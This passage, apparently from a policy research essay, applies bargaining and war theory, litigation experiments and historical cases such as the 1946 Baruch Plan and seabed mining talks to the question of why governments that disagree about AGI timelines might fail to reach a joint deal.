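| 0 | 90% | 30% | 60 |
| 1 | 85% | 21% | 64 |
| 2 | 77% | 14% | 63 |
| 3 | 67% | 9% | 58 |
| 4 | 55% | 5% | 49 |

The gap between the two governments' beliefs widens at first, because the follower's doubts grow faster than the leader's. Each year without AGI multiplies both governments' odds by the same factor, about 0.61, so the leader's odds remain 21 times the follower's however long they wait. The gap in percentage points closes only as both beliefs approach zero. If each year without a deal also destroyed 5 percent of the gains, the governments would hold out for between six and seven years and lose more than a quarter of the total.

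Thanassoulis finds that delay requires both optimism and a willingness to learn, though very little optimism can be enough. An earlier version, *Optimal Stalling While Bargaining* (Thanassoulis, 2005), found that delay occurs over a wider range of beliefs when there are more potential buyers and when less is lost by waiting. Yildiz adds that if the seller is almost certain that a rival exists, the buyer may give in because the seller would take too long to change its mind.

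The comparison with AGI leaves out a lot. A rival buyer either appears or doesn't, whereas AI systems give many partial signs of progress. The model also fixes the arrival rate, so a disappointed leader can only become more doubtful about today's methods. A real government might instead decide that those methods need more time. If both governments had assumed a rate of 0.1 a year from the start, four years without AGI would leave their beliefs at about 86 and 22 percent, slightly further apart than at first. Both states can also spend money to bring AGI closer, whereas neither the buyer nor the seller can make a rival appear.

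### What would count as evidence

An observation brings two governments together only if their theories predict different things. Revenue from AI is hard to fake, but a government that expects AI to matter about as much as electricity also expects that revenue to grow. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that rapid revenue growth has a 90 percent chance if AGI is near and an 80 percent chance if it is not. Seeing that growth would raise a sceptic's estimate of the chance that AGI is near only from 20 to 22 percent. Now suppose the chance that AI runs a research programme for months without human direction is 50 percent if AGI is near and 5 percent if it is not. Seeing that would raise the same sceptic's estimate from 20 to 71 percent.

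AI incidents provide more evidence about how dangerous AI is than about when AGI will arrive, and a government that mainly fears its rival's AI may respond to an incident by seeking a bigger lead.

Benchmark records have a different weakness, because a sceptic can come to doubt the test. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, illustrate this kind of doubt with the example of nuclear residue in a country suspected of having a secret weapons programme. Finding residue at three sites looks like proof of the programme, but finding it everywhere suggests that the instruments are wrong.

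In an invented example, two governments watch AI systems set a new benchmark record every year. Both think the yearly chance of a record is 90 percent if AGI is near, 20 percent if AGI is far off and the tests are sound, and 90 percent if AGI is far off and the tests are easy to train for. The leader starts by putting 60 percent on AGI being near and 1 percent on it being far off with tests that are easy to train for. The follower puts 10 percent on each. After five records in a row, the leader is 98 percent sure that AGI is near and the follower is 50 percent sure. The gap has shrunk from 50 points to 48, and another hundred records would hardly change it, because the two remaining explanations predict the records equally well.

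The 2016 paper proves the stronger result that even a tiny doubt about how to interpret evidence can leave two people each almost certain of learning the truth, yet also almost certain that they will still disagree in the end. Their beliefs may converge for a long time and then diverge again. In one standard case, small doubts have little effect if both sides consider large departures from their assumptions extremely unlikely, as under a normal distribution. AI benchmarks probably don't meet that condition, since people already doubt whether they measure useful work.

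In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute read benchmark results differently from the experts it had surveyed, who could see many of the same results. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* said that recent benchmark performance suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A few months later, in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert still put AGI at 2050, under a demanding definition and assuming it arrived before 2100.

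That survey also asked about measurements by METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Another group of forecasters used METR's coding measurements to build its AI Futures Model, which predicts when the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters said their timelines had become slightly shorter and better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Replacing programmers is a lower bar than AGI, so their forecast is not directly comparable to a forecast of AGI. But the update shows that new evidence can make people firmer in a view without changing it much. In Yildiz's model, a firmer view means a larger n, which gives a rival less reason to wait for them to change their minds.

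A survey result can itself be disputed. In February 2026 the institute published a survey asking superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, when AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objected to calling the answers "bullish" about AI and argued that the full report differed greatly from the institute's summary. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, and a government with an AI programme to defend has a much bigger interest.

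### Proof that comes too late

If AGI has not arrived after three years, a forecast that it would has failed, but a forecast of AGI in twenty-five years can fail early only if AGI, or something close to it, appears. In the example based on Thanassoulis's model, the follower grows steadily more confident in its view until AGI arrives. If AGI arrived at the end of the second year, the follower would have put the chance that today's methods could produce it at 14 percent the day before, less than half its original estimate. AGI's arrival would prove the follower wrong, but by then the leader would no longer need a deal.

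Partial signs of progress could warn the follower earlier, but the most convincing sign may come dangerously late. AI taking over most AI research would be strong evidence for an intelligence explosion, but it would also be how the leader widened its lead. The evidence would appear first inside the leader's own companies, which would struggle to prove it to the follower without revealing their methods.

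Lawsuits usually leave more time. *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) studies cases in which decisive evidence, such as an internal memorandum, may come to light before the trial. If it does, both sides settle immediately, because they now agree on the verdict and can still avoid the remaining legal costs. States could also settle if decisive evidence arrived while the leader still had a lot to lose by racing. But if it arrived when the leader's odds were 99 to 1, only about 9 percent of the total would be left to bargain over under Forethought's logarithmic model.

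Until the evidence arrives, the two sides in a lawsuit compare the cost of waiting with what they hope to gain from it. Suppose two states face a 20 percent chance each year of evidence that would move 40 of the 100 units of gains from one to the other. If their optimism about which state it will favour is 0.5, waiting a year seems worth 4 units to them together (0.2 × 0.5 × 40). They will wait if they would lose less than that from another year of racing. In Vasserman and Yildiz's model, mildly optimistic parties settle at once or some time before the trial, more optimistic ones settle on the last possible day, and the most optimistic go to court unless the evidence arrives first.

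When evidence is likely to emerge during negotiations, the parties have a reason to wait for it. Vasserman and Yildiz therefore recommend holding discovery, when the parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other, early in the negotiations. In talks about AI, this would favour running any joint tests of advanced models in the first few months. If the tests were spread over several years, each government could keep hoping that the next test would prove it right.

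## Do informed governments really go on disagreeing, and does it stop agreements?

Two confident governments can block a deal only if each stays confident after hearing what the other thinks. A 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann suggests that rational governments would not stay confident. It shows that people who start from a common prior must agree on how likely an event is once their opinions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

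In an invented example, two governments at first give the leader an even chance of winning the AGI race. Each then runs a secret test that picks the eventual winner four times out of five. Each test picks the government that ran it, so each government now puts its own chance at 80 percent. If they honestly exchange these estimates, each can work out what the other's test showed. The two results cancel out, and both governments return to even odds.

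Now suppose the two governments have different priors, and each puts its own chance of winning at 80 percent before running any test. After the same two results, each puts it at 94 percent. When they exchange estimates, the results again cancel out, but both governments only return to 80 percent, and they have no more information to share. Beliefs that far apart can still leave no split that both would accept.

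Aumann recognised that his theorem could be evidence against a common prior, because some people "respect each other's opinions and nevertheless disagree heartily" (quoted in Yildiz). Related theorems imply that rational traders with a common prior would not bet against each other after receiving new information, yet traders appear to do so all the time. Yildiz argues that a common prior is least plausible for one-off events. Litigants can look up how often a judge has sided with defendants, but a plaintiff who thinks her case is unusual may give that record little weight. Governments do not have even that kind of record for AGI races, because none has happened before.

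### What a rival's willingness to fight reveals

Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that mutual optimism cannot cause a war between rational states. In their introductory example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything.

Alice might want to play if she rolls a 4, because it beats three of Bob's possible numbers and loses to only two. But Bob will reason the same way and play only if he has at least a 4, so she can at best tie. Once both players refuse to play a 4, a 5 can at best tie, so they refuse to play that too. Only sixes are left, and two sixes would tie and cost both players the fee, so Alice and Bob never play.

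Two governments with encouraging secret reports about their own forces are in a similar position. Each should ask why the other is willing to fight, and conclude that it has probably underestimated its opponent or overestimated itself. Fey and Ramsay prove that no war can occur in equilibrium under these assumptions:

- The two sides have a common prior.
- War is costly, and both sides know when it is about to begin.
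- War begins only if both sides stand firm, because either can choose a settlement instead.
- The terms of the settlement can depend on how strong the two sides really are, but not on how they behaved during the crisis.

The proof considers all the situations in which war would break out. Across those situations, each side's average chance of winning, minus its cost of fighting, must be at least as large as its average share under a settlement. The two chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares. Adding the two conditions together gives

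1 − total cost of war ≥ 1,

which is impossible if war costs anything.

The result also holds for some leaders who reason badly, such as those who ignore bad news. Fey and Ramsay write in their abstract that it also extends to different priors, but their paper supports only a limited version of this claim. They show that any game with different priors is equivalent to one in which the players share a prior but process information imperfectly. Their theorem still holds under some of these imperfections, and therefore under some differences in priors. They acknowledge that a common prior is critical to their analysis and that other pairs of priors may lead to war.

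The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a failed deal between two governments that have shared all their evidence and are each still 80 percent sure of winning. Each government learns nothing new from its rival's willingness to race, because it already knows what the rival believes and thinks the rival is wrong.

Even with a common prior, leaders may not draw the conclusions that the theorem requires. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) models states that are equally likely to be rich or poor. Rich states are harder to defeat but worth more to conquer. In an invented example, a rich state has 100 units, a poor one has none, and the winner of a war takes both states' units, minus a cost of 5. A rich state has an even chance against another rich state and a 90 percent chance against a poor one. If it reasons correctly, it expects 91.5 units from war, so it prefers to keep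 its 100 in peace. If it instead multiplies its average chance of winning by the average prize, it expects 101.5 and prefers war, because it overlooks that the richest prizes are the hardest to win. Two rich states that both made this mistake would together expect 203 units from a war that would leave 195.

### Can one side impose peace?

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reject Fey and Ramsay's assumption that either side can choose a settlement on its own. They give an example in which two states have an even chance of winning and war is worth a quarter of the prize to each. The settlement gives the first state four fifths and the second one fifth, so the second would rather fight. In Fey and Ramsay's model it can't, because the first state's choice to negotiate is enough to bring about the settlement. The model therefore produces peace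 even if neither side is optimistic or has any secrets. Slantchev and Tarar argue that a state that wants peace has to offer terms its opponent prefers to war.

In a standard model, one state makes a single offer to a dissatisfied rival, and only the rival knows whether it is strong or weak. Suppose a strong rival would win a war 75 percent of the time and a weak one 25 percent, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize by fighting. A strong rival will accept no less than 65 percent of the prize, while a weak one will accept 15 percent. Offering 65 percent guarantees peace but gives a weak rival far more than it would have accepted. The state making the offer does better on average by offering 15 percent, as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is strong is below about 71 percent. If the rival turns out to be strong, it refuses and they fight.

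Slantchev and Tarar call the first state optimistic if it is confident enough to make the low offer, and its rival optimistic if the rival is strong. War occurs in their model if and only if both are optimistic by these definitions. The two states still share a common prior, so this is a version of Fearon's private-information explanation of war.

Fey and Ramsay had already objected that, in models of this kind, a refusal reveals that the rival is strong. The other state would then like to make a better offer, but the rules of the model do not allow one. Slantchev and Tarar reply that a state may still be optimistic after a refusal if its rival could have one of more than two levels of strength. They also show that allowing endless new offers has an absurd result. A state that was happy with the status quo could prevent war by continuing to talk, so it would never concede anything, and its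 dissatisfied rival could never fight.

They also doubt that results about trade apply to crises. A trader with good private information wants to hide it so that the other side will agree to the trade, so agreeing to a bet reveals confidence. In a crisis, both strong and weak states want to look strong, so a threat to fight may be a bluff. The chain of inferences that stops Alice and Bob from playing no longer works if either can gain by pretending to have a high number.

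In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay respond that Slantchev and Tarar's model does not contain mutual optimism at all. Only one side in that model has private information, and the other side is "optimistic" about its offer succeeding, not about winning a war. If the other side also has even a tiny amount of private information, it is no longer true that war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay also drop their own earlier assumption that war needs both sides' consent, and let either side start one.

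### Either state can walk away

An AGI project most resembles the version in which either side can act alone. The leader can leave the project even if the follower accepts its terms, and the follower can continue its own research even if the leader declares that it wants to cooperate. Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem is therefore of little use for predicting whether two states would form a joint project, even if they have a common prior.

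In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), Fey and Ramsay study this version in more detail. One of their examples has three types of country: those with a new offensive weapon, those with a defence against it, and those with neither. A country with the weapon has a 90 percent chance of beating one with neither, but only a 30 percent chance of beating one with the defence. In any other pairing, each side is equally likely to win. Each country knows only its own type and can either accept half the prize or start a war.

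Before considering how its opponent will behave, a country with either the weapon or the defence puts its chance of winning at about 57 percent. If war costs each side less than about 7 percent of the prize, both types expect to do better by fighting than by accepting half. In the game's only equilibrium, however, countries with the weapon attack and all others accept. A country with the defence reasons that its choice matters only if its opponent does not attack. Such an opponent has no weapon, so the defence gives no advantage and the odds are even. Two countries with the defence therefore stay at peace although both are optimistic, while a country with the weapon attacks a pessimistic country that has neither.

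Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that one optimistic side is enough to create some chance of war, and that war never requires both sides to be optimistic. They compare mutual optimism to two students sharing an office, and war to the light being on. If it is also on in offices with only one student, sharing cannot explain why the light is on.

This result assumes that the terms of peace are fixed. As an invented example, suppose both governments believe that the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning a race and that racing would destroy a fifth of the gains. The leader then expects to get 72 percent of the original gains by racing, and the follower expects 8 percent. The leader would refuse an equal split, but both would prefer a split of 80 to 20 to racing. One confident government can therefore block a treaty with fixed terms, but if the shares are negotiable, the question is whether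 the two governments' combined demands exceed the total gains. Fey and Ramsay (2011) define mutual optimism in bargaining as an empty contract zone, meaning that no split is acceptable to both sides. Even under this definition, they find that when both sides have private information, mutual optimism and war do not always occur together.

Another of their examples suggests a different danger for a joint project. No country in it expects to do better by fighting, and all of them stay at peace in one equilibrium. In another, war breaks out eight times out of nine. This is because only a vulnerable country would hold back, so any country that sees its opponent hold back concludes that it can win. A government might similarly take a rival's eagerness to join an AGI project as a sign that the rival's own programme was failing. It might then race, even though it would have accepted the deal before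 learning that its rival wanted it.

### Two sides with the same file

Experiments can test whether people with the same information disagree, and much of the evidence comes from lawsuits. *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993) used a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned 80 undergraduates and 80 law students to play the motorcyclist or the driver, and gave both sides the same 27 pages of testimony and other evidence. Each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess. The pairs then had half an hour to settle, and delay cost both sides money.

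The students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher on average than those playing the driver. Pairs were less likely to settle when their guesses were further apart. Secret information cannot explain the difference in guesses, since everyone had the same file.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review this experiment and several that followed. In one of them, with 94 pairs, half the pairs learned their roles before reading the file and half afterwards. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $18,600 in the first group and $6,900 in the second, and 28 percent of pairs in the first group failed to settle, compared with 6 percent in the second. Since the groups differed only in when they learned their roles, the experiment shows that bias can cause negotiations to fail. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that people who know which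 side they are on evaluate the evidence selectively.

These experiments do not fully meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem, because the students did not see each other's written guesses. But they had plenty of time to explain their views, and a large minority of those who knew their roles from the start still could not agree.

In one experiment, students read a description of the bias and took a short test to check that they understood it. Their guesses remained as far apart as before, and they were no more likely to settle. They expected their opponents to be biased, but not themselves. In another experiment, students wrote an essay arguing the other side's case as convincingly as they could. This did not significantly change how often they settled, and the gap between their guesses may have grown.

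Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. In an experiment with 49 pairs, it reduced the average gap from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 to 4 percent. The 4 percent was a single pair, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

Experienced negotiators have a similar bias. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a survey that asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own for setting salaries. The districts the unions listed paid about 2.4 percent more on average than those the boards listed, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. The presidents may have chosen their answers partly for tactical reasons, so the survey is weaker evidence of sincere disagreement than the experiments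 are. Yildiz notes that the presidents too recognised the bias in others but not in themselves.

### Malpractice cases and wars

Watanabe used records of Florida malpractice cases from 1985 to 1999 to estimate how optimistic litigants were. According to Yildiz's summary, at the start of a case the average plaintiff put the chance of winning in court at 0.96, while the average defendant put the plaintiff's chance at 0.30. Plaintiffs won about half the time, so they had overestimated their chances by 92 percent and defendants had overestimated theirs by 40 percent.

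Watanabe inferred these litigants' beliefs from when they settled and on what terms, without asking them, using a model in which optimism and learning cause delay. The model fits the records fairly well, predicting an average delay of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, compared with the actual 7.4. But if some litigants held out because they had secret information or were bluffing, the model could wrongly attribute their delay to optimism.

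Merlo and Tang (2019) also found optimism, using a different method, in *Bargaining with Optimism: Identification and Estimation of a Model of Medical Malpractice Litigation*. According to Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019), they studied 6,405 Florida cases from 1984 to 1999 and concluded that unrealistic expectations make settlement less likely. Their records cover almost the same cases as Watanabe's, so the two results are not independent. They also found that when injuries were more severe, patients were more optimistic but doctors were more pessimistic, and the two sides' combined optimism was lower. Higher stakes might likewise make governments less confident overall, though a severe injury to one patient is a poor guide to how states would behave in an AGI race.

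Lawyers who handle many cases are also overconfident. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked lawyers to set a minimum goal for a case headed for trial and estimate their chance of achieving it. Even those with at least ten years' experience overestimated their chances by 9 percent on average. Lawyers who were very confident did little better than those who were not, which suggests much of their confidence did not come from knowing more about the case.

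However, most disputes settle. *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* estimates that 95 percent of civil cases do. In the lawsuit formula, the 66-percentage-point gap in Watanabe's estimates would prevent a settlement unless a trial cost the parties together at least 66 percent of the sum at stake. The parties must therefore usually learn something before the trial, care about more than the average award, or start out less optimistic than the model suggests.

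Evidence from arbitration also shows that optimism does not fully explain why bargaining fails. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any award, while in final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one of the two sides' offers, so an optimistic party might hold out for a complete victory. Farber and Bazerman found that parties settle more often under the final-offer rule, and argued that optimism alone cannot account for this. However, each side chooses its own offer and has a reason to make it moderate, which complicates the comparison.

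The evidence about war itself is much thinner. In *Overconfidence in wargames* (Johnson and colleagues, 2006), volunteers played the leaders of two countries in a dispute over diamonds. On average the players were overconfident about how well they would do, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. However, the game did not test whether two well-informed sides would have had a deal both could accept if they had been less confident.

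Governments rarely record how likely they think they are to win a war, which makes their optimism hard to study statistically. Bas and Schub (2016), in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*, used secret military alliances before and during the First World War as a proxy, because a state with a secret ally knows that it is stronger than its opponent thinks. They found that this hidden strength made conflict more likely. This is evidence that optimism based on private information makes conflict more likely, but it does not show that governments would have fought if they had known about each other's allies and still disagreed.

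### From students and litigants to governments

The experiments show that people can disagree about the same evidence and that this can stop them from reaching an agreement, but they don't measure how large the disagreement would be between governments. Students play a role for an hour and have only a few dollars at stake. Governments have intelligence agencies and years to prepare, which could help them correct some mistakes. But an official whose career or budget depends on the national AI programme has a much stronger reason than a student to read the evidence favourably.

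The lack of precedents makes large disagreements more likely. Florida litigants had lawyers who could compare their case with thousands of others, yet Watanabe estimates that their initial beliefs were still far apart. If two risk-neutral governments were as optimistic about winning an AGI race as those litigants were about winning their cases, the race would have to destroy about 40 percent of the gains before they could agree on a fixed split. The estimate shows that the 60 points of optimism in the example of two states that are each 80 percent sure of winning are not absurdly high, though it is not a forecast for governments.

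Lawsuits also give the parties more chances to correct their beliefs, because discovery comes before the trial. Learning matters in Watanabe's model because parties who learn nothing either settle on the first day or go to court. By contrast, the clearest evidence about AGI might come too late for a deal.

The experiments on reducing bias are easier to apply, because the bias appeared even when both sides had the same documents. A government cannot read the evidence before knowing which side it is on, but it could ask its own experts to list reasons its AI programme might lose. The students' lists helped without being shown to their opponents, so a government could keep its list secret. However, nobody has tested whether this would work in a ministry where the officials who write the list also have to defend the programme.

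## What happened when states disagreed about the value or date of earlier technologies?

Governments bargaining over new technologies have had far more at stake than the students and litigants in those studies. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy. More than a hundred countries later agreed on how to divide the profits of deep seabed mining, but the United States refused to sign the treaty containing those terms. The United States and its allies agreed on temporary terms for satellite communications in 1964 and replaced them in 1971.

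### Atomic energy in 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Under international control, it would have given up that monopoly in return for protection against a nuclear arms race. The Soviet Union would have given up its own bomb programme and admitted outsiders to its mines and factories. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), both countries could also hope for civilian benefits, since many people then expected atomic energy to bring cheap electricity and new medicines.

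How much the United States would be giving up depended on how long its nuclear monopoly would otherwise last. The government's science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant thought in September 1944 that the lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Most later estimates were longer. The historian Michael Gordin traces many of them in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made another in early 1946. The table gives these estimates as dates.

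| Who made the estimate | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 1947–48 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project, to the War Department | September 1945 | 1952–55 at a peacetime pace |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960–65, probably late in that range |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Early 1946 | 1951–53 with foreign help, 1961–66 without |
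| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than any of the post-war estimates in the table. Groves had more secret information than anyone else, yet the estimate he gave the Senate was at least eleven years too late. He knew that his own organisation controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and he thought the ruined Soviet economy could not build a nuclear industry. He did not account for Stalin's willingness to build one regardless of the hardship to civilians. Gordin also finds that the estimates followed institutional interests. The Air Force, which would deliver the bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it later. Many forecasters said "five years" without specifying whether they meant a first test or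 a usable stockpile, and some were still saying it years later.

Historians know less about what Soviet leaders expected. Stalin launched a crash programme in August 1945, as David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and a June 1946 government decree set January 1948 as the target for having a plutonium bomb ready to test. The target suggests that Soviet leaders were planning for a much shorter American monopoly than Groves was, though it was not necessarily a forecast. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Stalin thought he could catch up, or offset the American bomb with larger conventional forces.

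Such beliefs could affect a deal. Suppose a hypothetical agreement signed in 1946 would take five years to carry out. An American official who agreed with Bethe and Seitz would expect the monopoly to end in 1951 anyway, so the United States would lose almost nothing by signing. One who agreed with Groves's Senate testimony would think the United States was giving up another nine to fourteen years of monopoly. A Soviet leader who expected a bomb in 1948 would see the same agreement as three extra years at America's mercy.

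The first detailed American plan was *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and every plant that could make bomb material, and the United States would transfer its facilities in stages. The report described the American monopoly as temporary and predicted that the situation would change "profoundly" within five to twenty years. It also reassured Americans that if the plan broke down during the transition, the existing plants would still be in the United States.

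Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made it harder for Moscow to accept. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no right of veto, and an early survey of Soviet uranium. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would guarantee to eliminate its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their secrecy about their research and about their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Five days after Baruch presented his proposal, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet counterproposal that put disarmament first. States would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its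 own laws.

Neither side would go first. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that stages that balance the two sides' advantages are hard to design, and harder if the sides disagree about how strong they are and how much each stage is worth. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

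There is some evidence that forecasts of a long monopoly contributed to this failure. Most American policymakers looked no more than about ten years ahead, and many were sure they could keep their lead that long, so Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that they worried too little about an arms race. But long forecasts did not always reduce officials' interest in a deal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a rival without foreign help might need twenty years to build a bomb, yet they wanted the United States to pursue international control before other countries had one, while it was still in a position to lead. Secretary of War Henry Stimson argued in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) that whether the Soviets needed four years or twenty mattered much less than whether they were willing partners by the time they succeeded.

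Inspection was a harder obstacle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no realistic way to ensure that a country with an atomic industry was not secretly building bombs, and doubted that any great power would trust foreign inspectors' reports. They also did not want foreigners inside American plants. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, and a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to be free of outside control, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing it as an existential threat.

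It was also doubtful that the United States would carry out its threat to punish violators. After a discussion with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in April 1946, Baruch's deputy John Hancock wrote that dropping atomic bombs because a foreign nation had broken the rules would severely strain the country's "moral fibre". He called this the crux of the issue.

If everyone in Washington had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949, Baruch might have offered to disarm sooner. It is much less likely that Stalin would have accepted, because he already expected to get a bomb quickly and would still have had to let inspectors in. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, but they caution that it is a single case and the Soviet side is poorly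 documented. Disagreement about the date probably made the American terms harsher, but it was not what ruled out a deal.

### Minerals on the deep seabed

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Most of the companies able to mine them came from rich countries. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction to be the "common heritage of mankind". The convention tried to share the benefits of mining through payments from miners, an international mining company called the Enterprise, and sites reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries (Jaeckel 2016). These arrangements were the hardest part of the treaty to negotiate, according to the International Seabed Authority (2022), which the convention created to regulate mining.

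Countries began with very different ideas of what the seabed minerals were worth. Arvid Pardo, the Maltese ambassador who brought the subject to the United Nations in 1967, suggested that an international agency could have $5 billion a year to spend on poor countries by 1975, though his figure included other seabed resources, such as oil. Mining companies stressed the cost of untested equipment and the risk that metal prices would fall. Because higher forecasts justified higher fees, both sides had a reason to exaggerate, and their public figures may not have matched what they believed.

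The negotiators found a way to choose the reserved sites without agreeing on a forecast. A company applying for a licence had to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose which half to reserve. A company that expected to lose the better half had a strong incentive to divide the area evenly, whatever price it expected for nodules.

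The payments were harder to agree on. India, speaking for developing countries, proposed that companies pay $60 million for each site before mining began, while the United States wanted no initial fee. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a computer model that estimated a mine's costs and revenues and calculated investors' returns under any set of fees. Although the American government had funded the model, delegates from both camps came to trust it, partly because its results embarrassed both.

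The model showed that India's fee would be ruinous, because a company would have to pay it about five years before it earned anything. If investors required a return of 15 percent a year, they would be owed about $121 million on a $60 million payment by the time production started. But the model also showed that a mine could afford a smaller fee, contrary to what the companies had told American negotiators, and both sides changed their positions.

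The model could calculate how a fee would affect profits at a given metal price, but it could not predict the price. The negotiators therefore made the payments depend on profits. Sebenius (1984), who was a member of the American delegation, analyses these negotiations in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*. A company could choose to pay a royalty of 5 percent of the value of its metals for ten years and 12 percent after that, or a lower royalty of 2 to 4 percent plus a share of its mining profits. The table shows that share, which rose in steps like an income tax.

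| Slice of the year's return on investment | Share owed before the company recovers its development costs | Share owed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 percent | 35% | 40% |
| 10 to 20 percent | 42.5% | 50% |
| Above 20 percent | 50% | 70% |

A hypothetical mine that cost $250 million to develop and has recovered that money would owe $8 million in a poor year, with mining profits of $20 million, and $40 million in a good year, with profits of $75million. A government that predicted high profits could expect payments like those in the good year, while a company that doubted the prediction would expect to pay much less. The choice between the two schemes also helped, because a company confident of high profits could take the flat royalty and keep the rest.

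The delegates had largely settled these terms by 1980. In April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and President Reagan announced in July that he would not sign. He objected mainly to limits on production, a requirement that companies sell their technology to the Enterprise, and what he considered too little American influence over the Authority. He also objected to a review conference that would meet fifteen years after commercial mining began. If that conference could not agree within five years, three quarters of the member states could change the mining rules for all members, including those that had voted no.

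The countries agreed how to divide the gains despite disagreeing about their size, but they failed to agree on who would run the system and who could rewrite its rules. The American refusal also followed a change of president, and the previous administration might well have signed.

*Conflict Resolution* (Broadus and Hoagland, 1984) describes how governments and companies kept competing for sites after the vote, both inside and outside the convention. But metal prices were disappointing, and commercial interest in nodules remained "on hold" for decades, in the words of a market study published by the International Seabed Authority (2022). In 1994 a new agreement removed the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the majority's power to change the rules. It also replaced the detailed payment rates with general principles. Under these principles, payments should be fair, simple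 and similar to those for mining on land, and the Authority should consider either a royalty or a royalty plus a share of profits, according to a later International Seabed Authority (2022) document.

Lower expectations made it easier for developing countries to give up these powers, because power over an industry that did not exist was worth little. But the change also followed the end of the Cold War, when many governments had become more favourable to markets. The other members also had a strong reason to compromise, because the convention was about to take effect without most of the rich countries that would have to pay for it. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* defends the long-standing American position that the country needs no one's permission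 to mine there.

The profit-sharing rates were dropped before any company had paid them, so nobody knows whether miners would have reported their profits honestly. The idea has lasted, and the International Seabed Authority's *MIT Financial Model* (2023) compared four payment systems, including one with a royalty that changed with metal prices and another that combined a royalty with a share of profits.

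### A satellite system on temporary terms

In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in communications satellites and wanted to build a worldwide system quickly. It needed partners, because a telephone call by satellite requires a ground station at each end. The partners would share ownership of the satellites, the revenue from calls and the contracts to build equipment.

The American company Comsat, which Congress had created to run the satellite system, had the technology and could begin almost at once. European governments had invested in undersea cables and were less sure how soon satellites would pay. They also expected their own industries to become competitive within a few years, so they did not want lasting terms based on how weak those industries were in 1964.

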